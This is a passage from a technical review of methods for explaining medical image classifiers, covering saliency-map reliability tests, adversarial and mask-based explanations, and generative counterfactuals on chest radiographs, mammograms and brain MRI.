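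Woods and colleagues also object that an imperceptible change to the image can invalidate a heat map completely. But their change altered the network's answer, and a different answer should have a different explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues ran a stricter test by keeping the label fixed. For an image x with heat map I(x), they looked for a perturbation that would

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged label,

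where D measures how much the two maps differ. One version of the attack reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version concentrated importance in a region chosen beforehand.

The experiments covered gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference image. The test set was 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small standard network, had classified correctly. Randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 8 grey levels left the old and new maps with, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels in common. The deliberate attacks altered the maps far more, although the network's confidence hardly changed. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the targeted attack moved the marked region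 to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate.

This instability comes from the network's curvature. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so no perturbation can alter its gradient map. For a curved score, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore stress that the maps are correct. Each map accurately shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, and the two maps differ because that sensitivity differs.

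Two films that look the same and receive the same report could have heat maps that highlight different parts of the lung, which would still be a problem for a radiologist. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses such a map to choose where to take a biopsy.

They suggest training networks to be less nonlinear, which is close to what Woods and colleagues did with their gradient penalty. Robust training may therefore improve heat maps as well as adversarial explanations, and radiologists in the study by Han and colleagues rated the gradient maps of robust networks much higher. However, a network whose labels are hard to change may still have unstable maps, because the perturbation that most affects the map can point in a completely different direction from the one that most affects the score.

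Ghorbani and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or LIME, so their results do not directly support Woods and colleagues' criticism of those methods. Adversarial explanations may be unstable too, since the search for them starts from the same gradient as a gradient map. Running the search on pairs of nearly identical films with the same label and comparing the perturbations would test this.

### Heat maps from networks that have learned nothing

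A heat map should change if the network behind it loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In the data test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, those maps could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

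Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. In the parameter test, the maps from both methods barely changed, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training.

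Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, by randomising its layers from the top down. The outline of a bird was still visible in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation with the original map, computed with signs intact, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline. With a black baseline, a bright nodule in a dark lung would stand out in the map of a radiograph even if the gradient were random. A radiologist could easily mistake this for evidence that the network had found the nodule.

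Later work questions how much these tests can show. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how one randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it also depends on the images and the task. To control for this, the second paper uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should mark only the object that determines the label. Both gradient maps and guided backpropagation passed this test, so guided backpropagation may have failed the original test partly because of the pictures used.

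Researchers still use the parameter test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the heat maps of a new network design, finds that randomising the weights changes the maps a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the marked regions. This conclusion is too strong. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map could still mark the wrong region.

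An adversarial perturbation should pass the parameter test, because the search computes it from the network's gradients. But one would have to compare the perturbations rather than the altered images, because a radiograph with a small perturbation looks much like the original whichever network was used, just as the bird's outline survived in the integrated-gradients maps.

### Evidence from chest radiographs

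Two benchmarks tested heat maps on chest radiographs. In 2021, Arun and colleagues examined eight methods on radiographs showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They checked how well the maps located the disease, whether they changed when the network's weights were randomized, and whether they stayed consistent between trained networks. Every method failed at least one test, and networks trained to locate the disease did better. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven located findings less accurately than the radiologists, and the gap was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

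Grad-CAM has difficulty with small findings partly because it works on a coarse grid. Many standard networks reduce a whole image to a grid of 7 × 7 positions. A JSRT film is about 36 cm wide, so each position would cover a square about 5 cm across. A nodule 19 mm wide would fill only about a tenth of that square, and Grad-CAM could not outline it even if the network detected it well.

A heat map can describe the network correctly and still match a radiologist's outline poorly, because the network may rely on a shortcut outside the outline. Benchmarks based on such outlines are therefore better evidence of whether heat maps can locate disease than of whether they describe the network correctly.

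The closest work to a direct comparison of heat maps and adversarial changes on radiographs is Nakajima's (2025) master's thesis at Kochi University of Technology in Japan, *A Study on Explainability of Medical Image Classification Models Using Adversarial Techniques*. Nakajima trained one network to detect pneumoconiosis (lung disease caused by inhaled dust) and another to detect an enlarged heart. The datasets had 236 and 718 radiographs, and both networks were about 97% accurate on test sets of only 35 and 72. Nakajima perturbed each test radiograph in five steps, following the sign of the gradient, and kept the pixels whose values changed in the same direction at every step. For one radiograph showing pneumoconiosis, changing only these pixels made the network classify it as disease-free with 99.2% confidence, compared with 99.7% for the full perturbation.

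Nakajima found that the adversarial changes roughly coincided with the regions marked by Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation for both diseases, while Woods and colleagues found the opposite. The size of the abnormalities may partly explain the difference, since an enlarged heart is far bigger than a nodule. Nakajima also blurred the perturbations to make them easier to read, which can turn speckle into distinct regions. Like Woods and colleagues, he compared the perturbations with the heat maps by eye, and agreement with guided backpropagation means little if that method largely outlines edges.

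Nakajima also compared the adversarial changes with those of CycleGAN, an image generator that learns to convert films from one class to the other. For enlarged hearts, CycleGAN altered roughly the same region as the adversarial search. For pneumoconiosis, it altered the whole lung, while the adversarial changes followed the lung's border. The classifiers assigned CycleGAN's images to the intended class in only 43% of pneumoconiosis cases and 77% of enlarged-heart cases, and the images that failed are poor evidence of what would change a classifier's answer.

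The most useful result of the thesis is that the network may have learned a shortcut. Lowering the contrast at the lung's border made the network classify the lung as healthy, and raising it made the network classify the lung as having pneumoconiosis. The disease normally appears as hazy patches inside the lung, so Nakajima suspected that the network was using lung size. He measured the lungs in the 160 training films and found that the diseased lungs were about 8% larger on average (p ≈ 0.003). Most of the diseased films came from one hospital in Kochi and most of the healthy ones from an American collection, so differences in equipment could explain the difference in size.

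This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the network used it. A program had cut the lungs out of each film before training, so the network might have been responding to how the cut edges looked. Resizing the lungs and running the network again would help to distinguish these two explanations. Grad-CAM had also highlighted the border, but the adversarial changes showed in addition which way the contrast had to move to change the network's answer.

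A second thesis from the same laboratory, Shiiba's *Explainability of Chest X-ray Image Classification Models Using Adversarial Examples* (2026), raises a difficulty for the overlap argument. Shiiba applied seven attack methods to two kinds of network, a convolutional one and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of square patches. The X-rays showed pneumonia, enlarged hearts or pneumoconiosis. He then blurred the perturbations and marked the 15% of each image that had changed most. These areas tended to lie on the edges of the body, bones and organs rather than on diseased tissue, and he suggests that the networks had learned the contrast of the whole image.

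The location of the changes also varied with the attack. When the convolutional network distinguished pneumonia from healthy lungs, the fast gradient sign method mainly changed the edge of the body, the ribs and the border of the lungs, while DeepFool changed the inside of the lungs, the neck and the jaw. On the vision transformer, DeepFool's changes gathered at the centres of the square patches, which probably reflects the network's design more than any disease. If two attacks on one network alter different places, a heat map cannot match both, so a mismatch with one does not show that the map is wrong.

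Shiiba's maps need some caution because the fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, which makes the size of a change a doubtful guide to importance. In several cases he also used different attack settings for the two networks, and he did not compare the results with heat maps. Both theses are student work with results judged mostly by eye, so they cannot settle which method is more faithful, but they suggest that adversarial explanations should be reported with the attack that produced them.

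The methods differ in what they show as well as in what a user has to supply:

| Method | What it shows | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Pixels where a small change would alter the score quickly | The network's weights and one backward pass | Features whose effect has levelled off; readable shapes, in most ordinary networks |
| Integrated gradients | How much each pixel adds to the score compared with a baseline image | The weights, a baseline and many backward passes | Pixels that match the baseline; the difference between the network's evidence and the image's own outlines |
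| Grad-CAM | Regions containing patterns that count towards a class | Access to a convolutional layer and one backward pass | Small findings, fine detail and features absent from the image |
| LIME | Regions that must be visible for the network to give its answer | Only the network's outputs, but for many partly hidden copies | The form of the feature; anything smaller than a superpixel |
| Adversarial explanation | A change in brightness or shape that would raise or lower a class's probability | The weights, a robust network, a target, a change budget and many backward passes | Features that mattered but that the search did not need to change |

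## Limiting the change to small regions or smooth deformations

People can usually interpret an adversarial explanation only if it comes from a robust network, but a hospital that has bought a classifier can seldom retrain it to be robust. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and penalize changes to the image that people find hard to interpret. For example, a penalty can keep the change within a few compact patches, or let the search move tissue but not alter its brightness or color.

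### Masks that remove information

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let the search decide where to remove information from a photograph but not what to put in its place. Every pixel has a mask value m between 0 and 1. At 1 the pixel keeps its original value, and at 0 it takes a replacement value, which can be an average colour, random noise or the value from a blurred copy of the photograph. In between, it gets a mixture. The search minimises

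λ Σₖ (1 − mₖ) + p(x; m),

where p(x; m) is the probability that the network assigns to the class after the masking. The first term keeps the removed area small, and the second makes sure that removing it lowers the probability.

Even with so little freedom, the search produced masks that exploited the network. On one photograph the mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup, and on another it made sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it should have removed. To counter this, Fong and Vedaldi computed a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarged it eightfold, and they shifted the image a few pixels at random during the search. They also penalised the mask's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, which is low for smooth masks.

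Fong and Vedaldi compared one of their masks with a heat map from another method, which had marked the back bumper in a photograph of a truck. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of the truck's class from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring the part their own mask had marked lowered it sharply. Their masks were poor when the object was very small, which is a serious drawback for nodules. They attributed this to the penalties, which suit large and easily visible objects.

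### Confining an adversarial change to patches

*Regularized adversarial examples for model interpretability* (Shoshan and Ratner, 2018) dropped the replacement image and let every pixel take any permitted value, as in an ordinary adversarial search. The images were mammograms (X-rays of the breast), where a dark or blurred region does not always mean there is nothing to see. A mask also cannot change a pixel that already equals its replacement, and a coarse mask would miss specks of calcium, which can be a sign of cancer and may be only one pixel wide.

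They started from a measure of how good such an explanation is, the Adversarial Perturbative Explanation score. The version for removing a class, for which lower is better, is

APE_D = (number of changed pixels)/N + TV(B)/N + p(x′),

where N is the number of pixels, B is a map with 1 at every changed pixel and 0 elsewhere, TV is total variation, and p(x′) is the probability that the class keeps in the altered image x′. The second term favours compact patches. A solid square of 20 × 20 changed pixels has a total variation of 80, one for each pixel edge on its border, while 400 scattered pixels have 1,600.

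A gradient search cannot minimise this measure directly, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all. Shoshan and Ratner therefore replaced the count with a smooth curve. If d is the absolute change to a pixel, its contribution is

S(d) = 2 / (1 + exp(−30(d − 0.01))) − 1.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an unchanged pixel contributes −0.15 to the penalty, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.87 and a change of 0.2 contributes 0.99. The first 0.1 therefore adds about 1.02 and the next 0.1 only 0.12, so changing one pixel by 0.2 adds less to the penalty than changing two pixels by 0.1 each. Squared Euclidean length favours spreading the change over more pixels, because the first 0.1 adds 0.01 and the next adds 0.03.

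The search then has two phases:

1. Start from the original image and follow the gradient of p(x′) + α ΣS + β TV(S), clipping pixels to the permitted range. At the end, keep as the mask every pixel that has changed by at least 0.01.
2. Start again from the original image, change only the pixels inside the mask, and minimise p(x′) alone.

The first phase also leaves changes of less than 0.01 outside the mask, and discarding them could bring the probability back up. The second phase compensates for this by changing the pixels inside the mask without a penalty.

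### The test on mammograms

Shoshan and Ratner tested the method on the Digital Database for Screening Mammography (DDSM), whose images average around 6000 × 4000 pixels. They trained a network on about 8,000 images to separate malignant from non-malignant mammograms and kept about 2,000 for validation, with no patient in both sets. The training data had one label per image and no lesion locations. The network's area under the ROC curve was about 0.8.

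For comparison they ran Fong and Vedaldi's masks on the same network, replacing pixels either with the darkest value in the image or with a blurred copy. Besides APE_D, they measured how many of the separate patches in each explanation touched a lesion that experts had outlined. The table gives the best setting for each kind of mask and all three settings of the new method:

| Method | Weights α and β | Pixels changed | Remaining probability | APE_D | Patches touching a lesion |
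|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi, darkening | 40 and 120 | 6.06% | 0.0881 | 0.1489 | 27.0% |
| Fong and Vedaldi, blurring | 40 and 120 | 19.1% | 0.0760 | 0.2679 | 11.9% |
| Shoshan and Ratner | 0.01 and 0.2 | 2.03% | 0.0003 | 0.0234 | 13.9% |
| Shoshan and Ratner | 6 and 120 | 0.04% | 0.0286 | 0.0291 | 29.1% |
| Shoshan and Ratner | 40 and 120 | 0.01% | 0.0174 | 0.0176 | 38.2% |

On a mammogram of average size, 0.01% of the pixels is about 2,400, and 6.06% is nearly 1.5 million. Strengthening the penalties nearly tripled the share of patches that touched a lesion, so whether a patch touched one evidently depended largely on the penalties.

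The difference in APE_D is less impressive than it looks, partly because the new method minimises a smooth version of the measure Shoshan and Ratner use to judge it. They did help the older masks by choosing the cut-off that gave the lowest APE_D on the same validation images. But a search that can give pixels any value will always need to change fewer pixels than one that can only darken or blur them, and on an ordinary network it can exploit the same fragility that other adversarial examples exploit.

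The lesion measure is more independent, and the lead on it is much smaller, 38.2% to 27.0%. Even at the best setting, about 62% of the patches missed every lesion. Some of those patches may still correctly show what the network uses, since it could be using tissue outside the lesions. It is also hard to know how far 38.2% exceeds chance without the rate for randomly placed patches.

Shoshan and Ratner acknowledge that the pattern looks like noise, although it mostly stays within well-defined patches. This is a further weakness, since a radiologist can see where the network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. Even the location could mislead, because a small patch of optimised noise might lower the score in many parts of the image. One could check this by forcing the mask onto a same-sized region of healthy tissue and running the second phase there. If the probability fell just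 as far, the original location would mean little.

### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, penalise what a change does to the network's inner layers as well as to the pixels. Their search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σₗ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖².

M is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the label changes when M falls below zero. The target for M, T, was −2 in most tests. Cₗ is the values in inner layer l. The search is an ordinary adversarial search when λ′ = 0, but with λ′ = 10,000 and λ = 1 it has to change the label while changing the inner layers' values as little as possible.

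Elliott and colleagues add the penalty because some changes grow as they pass through a deep network. If each of 16 layers enlarged a change by half, it would end up more than 650 times as large. A search for the smallest change will favor those that grow this way, which have little to do with the object in the picture. Robust training removes much of this fragility from the network, whereas Elliott and colleagues leave the network as it is and use the penalty to steer the search away from such changes.

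They tested this on everyday photographs with VGG-19, an ordinary network. They turned each perturbation into a heat map by squaring the change at each pixel and blurring the result. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew a box around the largest marked region and counted an error if this box overlapped too little with the true one. The error rate was 46% without the inner-layer penalty and 43% with it, compared with 48% for Grad-CAM. In another test, a heat map succeeded if its highest point fell on a named object. The penalty raised the success rate from 81.2% to 85.1%, but *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reached 88.0%. Its method builds on Fong and Vedaldi's masks but fixes the masked area in advance instead of weighting it with λ.

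These modest gains may be slightly overstated, because Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise using half of the photographs on which they measured the error rate. It is in some ways more surprising that, without the penalty, an ordinary perturbation located objects about as well as Grad-CAM once it was blurred. The speckle that Woods and colleagues saw on their nodule patch might likewise have been denser over the nodule, though they could not have noticed this by eye. But objects in ImageNet photographs often fill much of the frame, and a blur that works for them could erase the pattern over something as small as a nodule.

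The altered photographs still look the same as the originals. Elliott and colleagues conclude that adversarial changes are invisible partly because they grow through the layers and partly because many slight pixel changes add up. The penalty therefore improves where the change falls but, like Shoshan and Ratner's patches, gives a person no visible feature to interpret.

### Moving tissue instead of repainting it

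Alzheimer's disease shrinks parts of the brain, so a change in the brightness of single pixels is a poor picture of it. Peters, Lebrat and colleagues (2023), in *DBCE*, allow the search only to deform the scan. They lay a three-dimensional grid of control points over an MRI scan of the head. Moving a point drags the surrounding tissue with it, and a smooth curve (a cubic spline) spreads the movement between points. The search computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the positions of the points, moves them a little, redraws the scan and repeats until the answer changes. Three penalties apply:

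- One prevents the tissue from folding over itself, so that every deformation can be undone.
- Another keeps the total movement small and confined to few places.
- The last discourages movement outside a chosen region, normally the brain.

The search took about 33 steps, or eight seconds, for a scan of 256 × 256 × 256 points.

Peters and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease, using 776 scans for training, 342 for validation and 520 for testing. When they deformed healthy scans until the network reported the disease, the changes mainly affected the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain), the temporal lobes and the area around the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Subtracting the original scan from the deformed one shows which tissue has shrunk and which has expanded, so a doctor can see how the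 tissue changed as well as where. Averaged over 235 patients, the changes were concentrated around the temporal lobes and ventricles, consistent with what doctors know of the disease.

They also trained the network four times from different random starting weights and compared the maps for the same scans. The average similarity was 0.745 on a scale where 1 means identical, well above the 0.5 that Arun and colleagues used as a threshold in their benchmark of heat maps.

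Some of this agreement may come from the constraints rather than the networks. Moving tissue of uniform brightness leaves the picture unchanged, so the difference between two scans will always stand out at borders such as the edges of the ventricles. The deformations for all four networks were also limited to the same brain region and subject to the same preference for small movements. The parameter test, which exposed a similar problem in integrated gradients, would show how much of the pattern remains when the network's weights are random.

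Restricting changes to plausible anatomy also limits which faults the method can reveal. Kelly and colleagues argue that clinical plausibility matters for modeling a disease but is not needed for auditing a classifier. For instance, a network that relied on a scanner's characteristic noise might still change its answer after a large enough deformation of the ventricles, and the explanation would look medically sound.

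This method works poorly for nodules. A smooth, reversible deformation may shrink a nodule to a dot, but it cannot erase one or create one in clear lung. On a radiograph, it would also move any overlapping rib. The method suits diseases that change the size or shape of organs, such as those that enlarge the heart.

In a final experiment, Peters and colleagues let only one anatomical region deform at a time. Few of these restricted searches changed the network's answer from healthy to Alzheimer's disease. The researchers infer that the network combines evidence from separate parts of the brain, which makes it hard to name any one region as the reason for its answer.

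### Regions that destroy an answer and regions that suffice for it

When evidence is spread over several places, "the region that matters" can mean two things. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) distinguishes the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification (the smallest destroying region) from the smallest region that allows a confident classification by itself (the smallest sufficient region).

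Imagine a square lesion of 400 pixels, divided into quarters of 100 pixels each. Suppose that a network reports "nodule" when it can see at least k of the quarters, and that covering a quarter removes its evidence without adding any. The smallest regions then depend on k:

| Quarters the network needs (k) | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest destroying region | Smallest region that is both |
|---|---|---|---|
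| 1 | 100 pixels | 400 pixels | 400 pixels |
| 2 | 200 pixels | 300 pixels | 300 pixels |
| 3 | 300 pixels | 200 pixels | 300 pixels |
| 4 | 400 pixels | 100 pixels | 400 pixels |

If one quarter is enough, the smallest sufficient region contains only a quarter of the lesion, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the rest. If the network needs all four quarters, the smallest destroying region also contains only one quarter and might mislead the doctor in the same way. There may also be more than one smallest region. When k = 1, any of the four quarters is sufficient, and *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) notes that real images often have several minimal sufficient regions.

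Both patterns occur in practice. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which a tiny region containing parts of one face and its whiskers was enough for over 90% confidence, while the destroying region was much larger. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that its method generally had to remove fewer pixels to delete the evidence for a class than it had to keep to preserve it. An adversarial change from "nodule" to "no nodule" is a destroying change, so it can leave out features that would have been enough by themselves for a "nodule" classification.

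Real networks are also less orderly than the example, in which showing more of the lesion can only help. In practice, a sufficient region is sufficient only against a particular background. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a set of pixels that was enough for a network to classify an image as a ladybug. Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to newt, even though the network classified the whole photograph as a ladybug.

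### Med-CAM and the smallest sufficient region

In *Med-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026) look for the smallest sufficient region in a medical image. For each image, they train a small network, in a few seconds, to output a mask that keeps some pixels and blacks out the others. The loss has three groups of terms. The first penalises differences between the masked image and the original in the classifier's inner layers, probabilities and label. The second favours masks that are small, smooth and close to pure black and white. The third penalises changes in the label when the hidden area is filled with random content, which partly addresses the ladybug problem.

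Suhail and colleagues applied the method to microscope slides of breast tissue, photographs of skin lesions, brain MRI scans and retinal images, using classifiers that were 79% to 89% accurate. On the skin photographs, the masks followed the outlines of the lesions closely, while Grad-CAM marked scattered blobs and some of the healthy skin. This comparison was only visual, and a sharp outline is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Suhail and colleagues also say the masks are guaranteed to preserve the diagnosis, but a loss term can only encourage this, and they do not report how often the label stayed the same.

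They report as a benefit that the classifier's average confidence rose after masking, from 85% to 96% on the breast slides and from 75% to 93% on the skin photographs. But if a mask only hid irrelevant pixels, confidence should stay about the same. One term of the loss rewards any rise in the probability of the predicted class, even above its original level, so the search may have found masks that raise confidence by hiding evidence against the class or by adding evidence for it.

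Dabkowski and Gal had warned of the second possibility. Filling a region with green, for example, may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". They also showed an almost invisible mask that stops a network from recognising a tabby cat. To make such effects less likely, they varied the filling at random between a blurred copy of the image and a noisy plain colour. In an image of a skin lesion, a network might mistake the jagged edge of a black mask for the irregular outline of a melanoma. The random backgrounds in Med-CAM should make this less likely, but the border between the lesion and the random content still has the same shape.

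The size of a sufficient region also depends on the network. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) found that larger models tended to classify the same image from fewer pixels, so a small region does not necessarily indicate a small lesion or a reliable classifier.

Sufficient regions are least useful when the answer is "no nodule". No particular spot makes a lung clear. On a healthy brain scan, Med-CAM marked the outer boundary and the central tissue. Kelly and colleagues give this as a reason to explain negative results with an altered image instead.

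## Making the change with a generative model

Most researchers who make altered images for medical classifiers use a second network, called a generative model, to make the changes. This model has learned to produce new images resembling a given collection, such as chest radiographs. If the search is limited to images the model can produce, every candidate should look like a radiograph, even when the classifier has had no robust training.

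### Searching in a latent space

A generator G takes a list of numbers z, the latent code, and returns an image G(z). Similar codes usually give similar images, so a gradual change in the code might gradually widen a heart or fade a nodule. The search then looks for a new code instead of a perturbation:

minimise over z: L(f(G(z)), t) + γ‖G(z) − G(z₀)‖².

Here f is the classifier, t is the desired output, L is the gap between the classifier's output and t, z₀ is the code of the patient's own image, and γ is the weight of the penalty on change. This is nearly the objective of a penalised adversarial search. According to *Generative Visual Rationales* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2018), the critical difference is that the search adjusts the code instead of the pixels. The paper's radiographs have 128 × 128 pixels and its codes have 100 numbers, so the search can adjust 100 values instead of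 16,384.

The chain rule shows what happens to speckle. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. The gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg, and a small step along it changes the image by a multiple of

J Jᵀ g.

The columns of J are the small changes that the generator can draw, and any part of g at right angles to all of them vanishes. The earlier classifier had weights of 0.1 on the 400 pixels of a nodule and a speckle of 0.01 everywhere else. If the generator can make nodules brighter or fainter but cannot draw speckle, the change will fall entirely on the nodule. The result is easy to read, but it leaves out the speckle, which accounted for 62% of the squared change in the pixel search.

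The three main kinds of generative model differ in how they obtain the code, if they use one. An autoencoder compresses an image into a code with its encoder and rebuilds the image with its decoder, so it supplies z₀ directly, though the rebuilt image loses detail. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to make images that another network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. The basic design has no encoder, so it needs an added method for finding z₀. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps. The search starts from a noisy copy of the patient's image, and the classifier's gradient steers each step, so the model needs no short code.

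### Heart failure in chest radiographs

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Chest radiographs in congestive heart failure*, tested the latent-space method on 103,489 radiographs. Their labels came from a blood test for BNP, a heart hormone whose level rises in heart failure. Only 7,390 radiographs had a BNP result within 36 hours. The researchers trained a GAN on the other 96,099, added an encoder, and trained a small model to estimate BNP from the latent code. At the usual BNP cut-off of 100 ng/L, the small model's area under the ROC curve was 0.82.

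To explain a high estimate, the program encodes the film and decodes it to get a "diseased" reconstruction. It then adjusts the code until the model no longer predicts heart failure, and decodes the adjusted code to get a "healthy" reconstruction. The explanation is the difference between the two reconstructions, shown in colour over the original film.

Seah and colleagues wanted to know whether such pictures could expose a bad model, so they deliberately trained one that memorised its films. It scored 0.99 on those films and 0.75 on new ones. A radiology resident and a radiologist, both co-authors, examined 50 explanations from each model without knowing which model had produced them. Each reader went through the set twice, giving 200 readings per model:

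| What the explanation highlighted | Correctly trained model | Overfitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 76.5% | 32% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 23.5% | 8% |
| Hazy areas in the lung | 17.5% | 6% |
| No sign of heart failure | 20% | 63.5% |
| Low body mass | 72.5% | 16% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for hazy areas. Both models worked from latent codes, so the contrast is good evidence that the pictures depend on the predictor as well as the generator.

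The count in the last row was unplanned. The readers noticed that the "healthy" versions often had thicker soft tissue around the chest, so they went through the explanations again to count these cases. The researchers then learned from the medical literature that obesity lowers BNP, so the model had probably found a real association. They also ran the search in the opposite direction on a 91-year-old man's normal film. As the target BNP rose to 4,000 ng/L, the heart in the image grew, fluid appeared, and finally a pacemaker appeared.

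The method explains only models that read latent codes, so it cannot explain a classifier that a hospital already has. The program also estimates BNP from the adjusted code without re-encoding the "healthy" picture, and the new code might give a different estimate. Nodules would be a problem at this resolution. On a film 36 cm wide, each of the 128 pixels across the image covers 2.8 mm, so a 5 mm nodule would be only about two pixels wide.

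### Subtracting the generator's own errors

Seah and colleagues subtracted one reconstruction from another because a generator never reproduces a film exactly. If they had subtracted the "healthy" version from the original film, every lost rib edge would have looked like a sign of disease. *Combining Similarity and Adversarial Learning to Generate Visual Explanation* (2020) builds a method around this problem. It trains one generator to draw an adversarial image a, which the classifier labels differently from the original x, and another to draw a "similar" image s, which keeps the label. Then

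x − a = (x − s) + (s − a).

The first bracket contains the detail lost when a generator redraws the film. The second contains the change that alters the label, and only this part serves as the explanation. The method requires both generators to make the same errors, so in its best versions they share most of their layers, and a penalty keeps their remaining weights similar.

The test used 14,863 chest radiographs, of which 6,012 showed pneumonia, and a classifier with an area under the ROC curve of 0.974. In one version, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of similarity, was 41.9 decibels between the original and the adversarial image and 52.6 decibels between the two generated images. This means the mean squared difference was about 12 times as large for the first pair as for the second. Subtracting the adversarial image from the original would therefore have shown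 mostly changes introduced by regenerating the radiograph.

The researchers also measured how much the 15% of pixels that changed most overlapped with boxes that experts had drawn around the disease. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was about 0.18 with two separate generators and up to 0.25 with the shared design. Averaging the maps from ten rotated, shifted or flipped copies of each film increased it further.

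But the changes to these films are not visible. A peak signal-to-noise ratio of 41.9 decibels corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.008, or two grey levels. The generators use the U-Net design, which passes fine detail from input to output, and their training does not require a visible change. In effect, the method produces a heat map. A generator makes the change readable only if it cannot produce the imperceptible patterns that fool the classifier.

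### Gifsplanation

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, wanted a method that would work with any classifier whose gradients are available. They train an autoencoder separately, with encoder E and decoder D, and compute a single gradient at the patient's code z = E(x):

z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z, x′_λ = D(z_λ).

A positive λ strengthens the finding and a negative λ weakens it. The program decodes images at several values of λ and joins them into a short looping video. It chooses the range so that the classifier's prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. Cohen and colleagues describe their aim as the exact opposite of an adversarial attack, because the decoder should prevent changes to isolated pixels that happen to affect the output.

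The choice of autoencoder strongly affects the explanation, even when the classifier stays the same. When Cohen and colleagues explained predictions of an enlarged heart with a long code, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the heart. With a shorter code the heart grew and shrank smoothly, and with a very short one the ribs disappeared. Longer codes produced worse-looking videos but more overlap with the experts' boxes. Cohen and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the overlap measure, but it could equally mean that the smoother videos left out part of what the classifier used. They settled on a code of 4,608 numbers for images of 224 × 224 pixels.

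The autoencoder removes some of the evidence the classifier responds to before the search starts, so the video cannot show it. When the finding was present, passing a film through the autoencoder without any shift lowered the prediction by an average of 0.12. For films with a mass, the main classifier's average prediction fell from 0.61 to 0.49, just below its threshold of 0.5.

Reconstruction should degrade nodules more than masses. A nodule of average size in the JSRT collection covers about 0.2% of the film, so leaving it out adds little to the average error per pixel that an autoencoder is trained to minimise. For a nodule detector, one would at least have to check that the output is still "nodule" after reconstruction.

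The method did well on Adebayo and colleagues' parameter randomisation test. As Cohen and colleagues randomised the classifier's layers, the method's maps lost their resemblance to the originals faster than maps from gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients. This is reassuring because a decoder that drew the same disease regardless of what the classifier computed would have failed the test.

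The results with the two radiologists were mixed. The videos raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on the five-point scale, compared with traditional heat maps (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false alarms, which made up half of the 240 predictions, also rose by 0.04 points (p = 0.57), although a useful explanation should have lowered it. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* reports a better result for masses: confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false alarms. The classifier sometimes mistook a port (a device under the skin for giving drugs) for a mass, and the video made the mistake obvious by shrinking the port.

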